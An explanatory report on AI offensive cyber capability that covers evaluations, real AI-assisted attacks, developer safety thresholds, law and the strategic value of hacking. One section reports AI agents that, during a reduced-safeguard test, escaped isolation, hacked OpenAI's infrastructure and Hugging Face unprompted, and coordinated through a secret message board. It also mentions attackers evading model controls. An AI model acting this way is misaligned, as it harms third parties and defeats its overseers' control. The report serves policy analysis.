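# Offensive cyber capability in AI models as a misuse risk and a source of state power

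## What is offensive cyber capability, and who uses it?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to enter, spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems without their owners' permission. Criminals use it to steal, intelligence agencies use it to read other governments' secrets, and armed forces use it to prepare for war. Until recently it depended almost entirely on skilled people. AI models now do a growing share of the work, and by spring 2026 the strongest could complete a simulated attack on a small company network without human help.

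The companies that build AI models treat offensive cyber capability mainly as a misuse risk, because criminals or other unauthorised users might exploit it. Intelligence agencies and military commands can use the same capability in their own operations, which gives them a reason to want the models.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is working code, or a method, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Software makers repair vulnerabilities by issuing patches, which each machine's owner then has to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could repair it, so called because they have had zero days' notice, though an attacker may have known of it for years.

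Other terms are less settled, and the National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) reports that different communities define them somewhat differently even within the United States. Newspapers call almost any break-in a cyberattack, but specialists in military and intelligence policy often reserve that word for operations that alter, disrupt or destroy systems or data, and call spying "cyberexploitation".

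### The steps of an intrusion

*Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, part of a 2009 National Academies study of American policy, lists three requirements for any intrusion, which are a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. It illustrates them with a locked filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way to reach the cabinet, which is easy if it is in a Washington office and harder if it is aboard the International Space Station. The payload is whatever the intruder does once the drawer is open.

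Suppose the target is a regional electricity company. The intruder first learns what software the company runs and which parts of its network face the internet, then finds a way in, such as a vulnerability with a matching exploit or an employee's stolen password. Old flaws often work as well as new ones because owners install patches late, sometimes for the good reason that a patch would break another program. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 44.5% of the intrusions Google recorded in the second half of 2025 to flaws in third-party software, up from 2.9% in the first half, while the share attributed to weak or missing passwords fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. The intruders mostly used flaws that were already public. These figures cover only part of the activity on one company's cloud.

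The first machine an intruder reaches is seldom the intended target, so the intruder secures that foothold, gains higher permissions, maps the network and moves from machine to machine while trying to avoid detection. MITRE, an American non-profit, divides an attack into 14 stages in a catalogue called ATT&CK. In *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) matches each stage with work that AI could do. He also stresses that although commands run in moments, the most sophisticated operations have often needed months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour.

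The steps up to this point are much the same for any intruder, but the next ones depend on who the intruder is. A thief inside the electricity company copies the customer records, or locks the billing system and demands payment. A spy copies the engineering plans and the directors' correspondence and leaves everything running. A military unit looks for the computers that control the power supply and, after finding them, may do nothing for years.

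According to the National Academies' study, spying and attacking differ technically only in the payload. A single payload can even do both, copying data early in a conflict and degrading the network later, on command. The study suggests that adding an attack function to a spying tool costs so little that officials buying such tools might sensibly do it routinely. Someone who learns to attack also acquires most of the skills for spying, and vice versa. A company that discovers an intruder still exploring its network therefore has no technical way to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to attack.

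The three work under different constraints. The thief can attack any company that has left a flaw unfixed. The spy wants particular information, has to extract it undetected, and hopes to return for more. The military unit needs its access to work on a day someone else chooses, which is one reason hacking has proved less useful to states than many experts expected.

### Purposes and people

Espionage takes information and leaves the system working. Herbert Lin, who directed technology policy studies at the National Research Council, describes such operations as usually clandestine and limited to the smallest intervention needed to get the information. Sabotage disrupts or damages systems. Withers gives the example of Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, which left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity. Extortion makes the owner pay, either to recover locked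 data or to keep stolen data private.

The labels can be misleading. For example, the 2017 NotPetya attack looked like extortion, but the software included no way to recover victims' files. It first hit Ukrainian businesses, then spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

Authorised security testing, also known as penetration testing, follows many of the same steps as an attack, but with the owner's permission, and it ends in a list of things to repair. Without that permission, the testing would be a crime. Both require the same technical skill, so a developer cannot easily build a model that excels at testing but is useless for breaking in.

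Criminal groups commit most of the theft and extortion. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a recent case in India, where the national computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that set off unauthorised payments. Espionage is carried out by signals-intelligence agencies, state bodies that intercept communications and break into foreign systems, the best known of which is the US National Security Agency (NSA). Military cyber commands prepare disruption and sabotage, and they too spend much of their time inside other people's networks. Since 2018, US Cyber Command's doctrine has been to maintain a persistent presence in those networks so that its operators can disrupt threats before anyone launches them.

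In the United States, the line between spying and attacking is largely legal. Separate titles of the federal code authorise military units to attack networks and intelligence agencies to spy on them. A 2005 Air Force doctrine document, quoted in the National Academies' study, favoured "dual-purpose" units that could work under both titles, on the grounds that peacetime intelligence work keeps attack skills in practice. China's hackers have also blurred the line between spying and attacking. American intelligence agencies found them widely present in US critical infrastructure and judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt it in a crisis.

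Contractors sell governments vulnerabilities, finished tools or whole operations, and sometimes also work for themselves. Defenders include companies' own security staff, software makers, hired testers and firms that investigate break-ins. They look for the same flaws as attackers, and once a machine is patched, a flaw can't be used against it, no matter who found it first.

States have long had advantages that no criminal group could match. The National Academies' study likens a talented teenage hacker to a good high-school football team and a major state to a winning professional one. Some software companies let governments inspect their source code. An intelligence service can bribe or pressure a supplier's employee to plant a hidden flaw, or steal a copy of a foreign weapon system and take it apart. AI affects these advantages unevenly. Anyone who can run a model can use it to search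 code for flaws, but they can't use it to get the software of a fighter aircraft that is never connected to the internet.

### What AI models now do

In this report, a model is a large program that has learned from vast amounts of text and code. Its learned parameters, called weights, are numbers stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with some independence. It is usually a model connected to software tools, which issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it finishes or reaches a set limit.

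The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a hacking task AI agents can complete alone. Its researchers time human experts on a set of self-contained tasks, or estimate the time where they have no measurement, and then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 they had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, rated at eight to twelve hours of expert work, on every attempt, so the test set was too easy to measure its ability properly.

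AISI also builds simulated company networks, which are more like the electricity company above. Mythos Preview completed one 32-step network in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second network that no model had solved before. AISI was testing a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one evaluated a month earlier in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so capability had jumped under the same product name. However, both networks were small and undefended, and the agent started with initial access. The results therefore cover only the middle and end of an intrusion, and they don't show how the same agent would fare against a well-run network with active defenders.

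Evidence from real attacks has also changed quickly. In September 2025, Withers described the practical effects of frontier AI on hacking as largely incremental. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google alerted the software's maker, which may have prevented this. The analysts also saw groups linked to China and North Korea using models to look for vulnerabilities.

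In November Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that waited for software makers to issue patches, worked out what each patch fixed, and attacked machines that had not yet installed it. Google did not attribute the attack to a state, but it said a separate group linked to China was building its own automated system, probably for espionage. Google also counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025, though the count does not show how many of them AI helped to find. In *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), Google's chief threat analyst says that most attackers still exploit known, unpatched flaws, but that the speed and scale of attacks have changed.

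*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker with a wider scope, had listed 289 reported attacks with stated or suspected AI use by mid-November. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. Those 25 cases seem to conflict with Google's "first", probably because Google sets a stricter test, covering everything from the discovery of the flaw to the break-in. The trend is clearer than the categories, with AI doing some of the attacking itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of 80 from 2025, and 79 of 177 from 2026. Governments have begun to confirm such cases. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland acknowledged its first five attacks by AI agents, of which four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. All these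 numbers include only attacks that somebody noticed and made public, so successful espionage is the kind least likely to appear in them.

### Who can run a model

How a developer releases a model determines who gets these abilities. Most frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters) on its own computers and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then scan for suspicious use, check who its customers are and train the model to refuse certain requests. Under trusted access, the developer gives vetted organisations capabilities that the public version lacks or refuses to provide. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

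| Form of release | Who can run the model | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Everything |
| Trusted access | Organisations that the developer has vetted | The terms and length of access; oversight of use depends on the agreement |
| Public hosted access | Anyone with an account | Refusals, monitoring and the closing of accounts |
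| Open weights | Anyone with the files and enough computing power | Very little, since nobody can recall the copies |

Attackers can get around the controls on hosted models. Google's analysts found them gaining anonymous access through middleware, software that sits between the user and the model, and registering accounts automatically to avoid usage limits. The Russian-speaking group in the November case used frontier models alongside models it ran on its own machines, where no developer could monitor what it did with them.

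Withholding means keeping a model, its weights or its strongest cyber functions from the general public, though a withheld model still has users, starting with its developer. Mythos Preview is the best-known case. Tom Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that Anthropic had suggested the model was too dangerous for public release and had brought in a coalition of large technology companies to deal with the danger.

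Decisions of this kind often depend on a cyber threshold, the level of offensive cyber capability at which a developer's policy or a government requires extra safeguards or review. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that link dangerous capabilities to required protections. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a review by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, found that these frameworks concentrate on help for low-skilled attackers. They generally do not discuss highly skilled and well-resourced groups, which the Forum concedes may be able to do the greatest harm. Signals-intelligence agencies and military cyber commands are such groups. This raises the questions of how far thresholds written for misuse also detect the capability that matters for state power, and who still holds that capability when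 a developer keeps a model from the public.

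## How do safety frameworks and laws define dangerous cyber capability?

OpenAI, Google and Meta publish cyber thresholds detailed enough to compare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, lists three catastrophic cyber outcomes and commits the company to assessing how much a model would contribute to each.

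Two terms recur in these documents. Uplift is the help a model gives its user beyond what the user could manage without it. A hardened target is a system whose owner has worked to protect it.

| Threshold | Capability named | Actor feared | Baseline for comparison | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | No type of user; OpenAI fears a larger volume of existing attacks, and models that bypass its own controls | What attackers could do without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021 | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the leadership decides, a board committee oversees | Stronger security; misuse safeguards before outside release; safeguards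 against misaligned models before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical (either condition is enough) | (1) Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, with no human help; or (2) devises and carries out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal | "Unilateral actors" | As for High | As for High | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
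| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at "severe scale" | "Threat actors" | A world without generative AI | "The appropriate governance function" within Google | A review of safeguards before outside release; security level 2+ for the weights |
| Meta, Cyber 1 to 3 | (1) Makes a hugely damaging attack substantially easier or cheaper; (2) automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular software; (3) runs fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale | State and non-state actors, with high or low skill | The cost and time needed without frontier AI | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | At High risk, release only after measures that bring the risk down to moderate; at Critical risk, limits on further development too |

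### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI sets two conditions for its Critical level. A model meets the first if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. It meets the second if it can invent a plan of attack and carry it out when given only a goal, even if the attack uses no unknown flaws. The lower level, High, covers models that let people run many more of the attacks they already run.

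OpenAI does not tie its High and Critical cyber levels to a type of user, although its biological thresholds do measure how much a model helps a novice or an expert. For cyber, it specifies a user only in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The middle of that framework's three cyber tiers repeats most of the High definition but describes the uplift as going to "small organizations". The top tier repeats the Critical conditions without specifying a user.

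AI companies' safety frameworks mostly define severe harm in terms of deaths and financial loss. OpenAI defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Meta refers to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Google refers to harm on a "severe scale" but does not quantify it. OpenAI and Meta focus on harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied. Meta leaves harms that develop gradually to other company processes.

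Espionage fits these definitions badly, because a spy leaves systems running and the damage may take years to appear. Meta's framework comes closest to covering it, with a scenario that includes the comprehensive theft of a company's critical intellectual property, but the scenario must still end in casualties or significant financial loss. The theft of a foreign ministry's correspondence may be a serious defeat for its government without causing any measurable financial loss.

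The baselines also matter more for some users than for others. OpenAI tracks only new risks, meaning that the attacker could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with older tools. This test mostly picks up new abilities for a small criminal group, but it would mostly pick up savings in money and staff for a signals-intelligence agency, which can already find zero-days. OpenAI and Meta both count such savings if they lead to severe harm.

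When Google decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other companies have made public. If another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Its response can therefore weaken as the capability spreads, even though the threshold stays the same.

Meta recently reworded its thresholds. In January 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds, Meta's first outcome was the automated compromise of a corporate network protected by best practice. In version 2 of Meta's framework, the network needs only typical security for its kind, but the attack must cause mass casualties or significant losses. Meta also used to require that a model find and exploit zero-days before defenders could patch them. The requirement is now that a model find flaws that would take expert teams a month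 or more to discover.

OpenAI plans a larger revision of its framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the framework's Critical level. It introduced stricter controls and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them, while some other work continued. The framework allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate, so outsiders have little way to tell whether a partial pause satisfied the rule.

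Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document whose contents mostly date from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published new cyber thresholds by early December. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, instead arranges safeguards by stage, with isolated test environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) after release.

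### Who counts as a threat actor?

A footnote in Google's framework defines misuse risk as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated [stolen] models to cause harm". The framework's glossary doesn't define "threat actor", which security specialists use for anyone who attacks systems, including states. An intelligence agency that stole a model and attacked a power grid would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers an agency that paid for access and spied on a rival, because the rival would call it a threat actor but its own government would not.

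States do appear in Google's framework as possible thieves of model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, has devised a scale of security levels for weights, with higher levels protecting against stronger attackers. For models at cyber uplift level 1, Google recommends level 2+, its own extension of RAND's level 2. The extra measures address insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state, although they may include exercises that imitate "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled intruders who often work for states.

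Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model. It argues that the benefits of higher security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, because automated defences and society could adapt after a theft. This argument is most plausible if the thieves use the model widely, so that defenders see the attacks and respond. An intelligence agency would try to hide both the theft and the later intrusions, which would leave defenders with much less to respond to. Google does accept significant harm to innovation in another case, recommending level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its own AI research teams.

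Google requires its other safeguards against misuse only for releases outside the company. It considers its ordinary background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by staff. It also says that small, private releases may pose substantially less risk than public ones. This makes sense when the concern is that one of millions of users will be a criminal. However, a release under contract to a single intelligence agency would also be small and private, and the number of users is a poor measure of what that agency could do.

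Other developers are more specific about potential attackers. In the Forum's comparison, Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's lower levels concern people with low or medium skill, but its highest also covers a model that enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to attack hardened targets in new and effective ways. Of the six companies compared, only Microsoft named such an actor in its threshold, and the description would easily fit a state agency.

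### Anthropic's table has no cyber row

The Forum's comparison also included a cyber definition from Anthropic that covered the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new table of thresholds has four rows, on known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but none on hacking.

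The row on automated research contains the most direct reference to state power in any of these company policies. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but it currently tests only AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model could therefore become far better at breaking into foreign networks without meeting the threshold.

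At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic also recommends that developers show that no user, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the weights. It recommends the same assurance about malicious employees, and would extend internal controls to the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

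Later versions do not seem to have added a cyber threshold. Anthropic's (2026) change log for the policy runs to version 3.3, effective from 26 May, and lists none among the changes since version 3.0. The log does show that Anthropic added a threshold for help to governments in March 2025. It covers models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

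Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview from public release without a cyber threshold in its policy that required it to. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, lists cyber risks among the threats that Anthropic assessed. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) According to the summary, the decision was a separate judgment about cyber capability that the policy did not require. Outsiders therefore have no published threshold for predicting whether Anthropic will withhold a future model.

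These documents also mention governments, usually in passing, as customers for AI models or as partners in checking them. Anthropic expects that its sabotage threshold may later apply to AI systems deployed within government. OpenAI planned to test Astra with "relevant government agencies". Google aims to share information with the authorities when a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, and Meta plans to give them summaries of the risks from its internal use, as appropriate. These passages don't discuss what a government might do with a model's hacking ability.

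### What the laws cover and exclude

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As enacted in September 2025, the Act defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must contribute materially in one of three ways:

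- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act covers help that a model gives a person with weapons, but it covers hacking only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The part on cyberattacks therefore does not apply to an intelligence officer or a criminal who closely supervises a model through an intrusion. Most company thresholds also cover help to human attackers.

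The Act also excludes risks that arise from lawful activity of the federal government. The exclusion does not cover the activity of foreign governments, and a developer with federal customers must still address the risk that criminals could use its model to cause a catastrophe. "Lawful" presumably refers to American law, under which an authorised intrusion into a foreign network can be legal even if the target country treats it as a crime.

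The legal definition sets a much lower bar for damage than OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI's governance framework uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while its Preparedness Framework uses thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released outside the company. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

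In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can do so and lists cyber offence as one of these risks. OpenAI's governance framework, which follows the Code closely on this risk, describes models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the impact of offensive cyber operations. The second possibility applies whoever the attacker is, so it could include a model that made an already expert agency much more effective.

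However, the AI Act leaves national security to the EU's member states. As adopted in 2024, it does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor runs them. The Act still covers a commercial model that an army also uses. European regulators can therefore require a developer to assess the cyber risks of its commercial model, but the Act gives them no say over how a French or German intelligence service uses a system reserved for national security.

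Both laws publish their definitions, unlike the US executive order of 2026, which relies on a classified threshold.

### Models that act without authorisation

Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into its network. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered them. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models were its own and included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability.

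According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target the company.

Outside reviewers have examined part of this account. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The 91-page analysis focused on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their analysis leaves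 out part of the affair.

Axios reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework already included the risk that a model with High cyber capability and enough autonomy could bypass isolation or monitoring. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, a level that calls for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment. But the breach began in an evaluation, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run or other internal use where models had access to tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol.

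This adds a new kind of attacker to the frameworks, but they still identify threats by whether the activity is authorised. Developers worry about customers who break the rules, thieves who take the weights, and models that exceed their instructions. A government agency that uses a model under contract, for purposes its own law allows, is none of these. The incident also shows that a developer can hold a dangerous capability before releasing it, since one of the models was unreleased and the company was running it with fewer safeguards than usual.

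### Why developers concentrate on misuse

The Frontier Model Forum suggests two reasons for paying less attention to highly skilled groups. These groups may get less immediate value from AI tools and may be more attentive to international norms. The first reason is plausible for an agency with many experts of its own, though groups linked to China and North Korea already use models to look for security flaws. The second is hard to reconcile with the discovery of Chinese hackers in American critical infrastructure.

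A better argument is that a company can recognise ordinary crime but would find government hacking much harder to judge. A developer can see what its customers ask a hosted model to do, so if someone is building software to lock hospital records for ransom, staff can identify the crime and close the account. An intrusion into a foreign ministry, however, may be a lawful intelligence operation in the country that carries it out and a serious crime in the country it targets. To judge it, a company would need to know the target, the purpose and the legal authority, which are often secret. It would then have to decide which governments to trust, and elected officials and courts have a stronger claim to make that decision than a company's safety team.

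This is a good reason for companies not to rank governments, but a weaker reason to leave states out of the assessment. A company can record that a model would make an expert agency much more powerful without deciding whether a particular agency should have the model. Microsoft's highest threshold partly allows this.

Companies that focus on misuse still face a political choice, because a developer that withholds a model and selects partners to receive it also decides which governments get the capability. In 2024 Anthropic described two tests for partners who wanted an exemption from its standard safeguards, namely their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. To apply those tests to an intelligence agency, Anthropic would have to judge that government's legitimacy, which companies are poorly placed to do.

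## How much power does hacking give a state?

A developer that wanted to include state use in its risk assessments would need some idea of what states gain by hacking. A hacking capability matters for state power when it lets a state spy on, coerce or disable rivals or citizens in ways they cannot match or resist. Most intrusions achieve far less than that. States have been hacking each other for about three decades, and scholars still disagree over whether hacking has changed the balance of power between them.

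### Five routes to power

Hacking lets a government learn what others are saying and planning. In 2010 and 2011, GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, hacked into Belgacom, a partly state-owned Belgian telephone company whose customers included the European Commission, Parliament and Council. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reports that the agency moved deeper into the network until it could secretly intercept the communications of people roaming with their smartphones. The value of such intelligence depends on how the government uses it, which usually stays secret.

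A state can also use hacking for sabotage. The United States and Israel used malicious software called Stuxnet to interfere with the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident.

Intruders sometimes break in and wait, to prepare for a war or crisis. Volt Typhoon, one of the Chinese groups found inside American critical infrastructure, is an example. In *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure*, the industrial-security specialist Dale Peterson describes such footholds as something the major powers tolerate from one another.

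Theft of technology works more slowly. The security firm Mandiant reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers stealing intellectual property kept their access to a victim's network for an average of 356 days. *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2020) cites estimates that Chinese theft costs the US economy between $250 billion and $600 billion a year. China's gain may be much smaller than the American loss, because a stolen design helps only an industry that can build from it.

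Governments also hack their own citizens. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised news about torture in the country's prisons. He sent them to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the link would have used three zero-days to infect his iPhone with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments. The Citizen Lab concluded that the Emirati government was probably behind the messages. The authorities arrested Mansoor the following year. A government that can buy spyware needs few hackers of its own, and if it controls the police and the courts, it can act immediately on what it learns about a critic.

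### Why sabotage has achieved so little

Stuxnet is the best-known state sabotage operation, and sceptics of hacking's power often cite it because it cost so much and achieved only a modest result. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that hacking gives strong states slightly more power over weak ones. This contradicted a popular view that the internet lets weak states threaten strong ones cheaply.

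In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay and Kello argued over whether hacking had transformed international politics. Lindsay pointed out that Washington had reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what it had already spent on agencies such as the NSA. Iran's defences were also careless, with default passwords and publicly known flaws left unrepaired. Even so, the planners spent years preparing and chose to make enrichment less efficient instead of wrecking the machines. Lindsay argues that the operation relied on secrecy, so they could attempt only what the Iranians might fail to notice.

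Lindsay also argues that a government that wants to threaten a rival with a hidden foothold has to offer some proof that the foothold exists, and the rival can then find and remove it. A surprise attack avoids this problem, but he thinks it changes little unless armed forces follow it up while the confusion lasts.

Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the net benefit of attacking with the net benefit of defending for a single operation between two particular adversaries. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers spent most of the money on intelligence, because they needed to know how the Iranians controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, the kind of knowledge that engineers pass on in person and never write down. Smeets adds that a Dutch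 agent posing as a mechanic helped to collect information about the centrifuges. However, Slayton also finds that both sides valued the programme at far more than either spent, so a determined government may still accept a poor return.

The most systematic case against sabotage comes from Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that anyone who depends on secretly exploiting another's systems faces a trade-off between three things:

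- speed, the time from the start of an operation until it takes effect;
- intensity, which combines how severely each target suffers with how many targets suffer;
- control over the target system and over the effects of manipulating it.

All else equal, hackers who gain speed, a larger effect or more control over an operation tend to lose some of the other two. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. A larger effect requires access to more systems, or to more sensitive ones, and each addition raises the chance that someone will notice the hackers. Careful hackers can reduce that chance, but they need more time and usually have to settle for fewer targets.

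Maschmeyer tested the idea on five disruptive operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, all attributed to hackers working for Russia. He interviewed 23 people in Ukraine and used leaked Russian documents and forensic reports.

| Operation | Time taken | Effect | Recovery | Strategic value, in Maschmeyer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption of the commission's computers | Within 20 hours | Negligible |
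| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power cuts | Within 6 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power cuts, smaller than intended | Within 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destruction of data in Ukraine and far beyond | Lasting damage | Some, but reduced by sanctions and other unintended costs |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data at about 200 targets, most of them in Russia | Reversible | None measurable |

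NotPetya and BadRabbit show the trade-off most clearly, because they shared much of their code. NotPetya spread by itself, escaped its makers' control and cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%. Its makers then spent twice as long on BadRabbit and limited how it spread, and it achieved almost nothing. Ukraine kept its pro-European course throughout.

Russia had unusual advantages in these operations, including spies inside Ukrainian institutions and familiarity with the Russian equipment in Ukrainian plants. If sabotage wasn't worth the effort there, it should be harder elsewhere. But five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and the same group, Sandworm, carried out four of them. Withers describes the role of cyberattacks in Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022 as relatively modest, which fits the pattern. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*,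 a reply to a critic, Maschmeyer (2022) adds that hacking tends to become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent.

More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, but Smeets thinks few of them understand what an effective one requires. He lists people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure, and considers people the most important. Besides hackers, a command needs linguists, analysts who know the target country, lawyers, and strategists who can connect an operation to a political aim. He notes that US Cyber Command could wipe an Iranian oil company's servers without changing Iranian foreign policy.

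### Small gains that add up

In The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that a state can lose its position in the world without losing a battle, because its rivals keep taking small advantages that add up. They think scholars who judge hacking by its power to threaten or destroy are measuring the wrong thing. Nuclear weapons provide security as long as nobody uses them, and armies fight only from time to time. Hackers operate every day, so on this theory a state has to keep the initiative constantly.

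Fischerkeller describes the typical operation as a fait accompli, in which one side takes a limited gain without needing to threaten anyone and keeps it because the victim would rather accept the loss than escalate. His strongest example is North Korea, which had stolen about $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges by 2020 and used the money for its weapons programmes, despite international sanctions meant to cut off such funds. The link between hacking and military strength is unusually direct in this case, although nobody can say how far the missile programme would have got without the stolen money.

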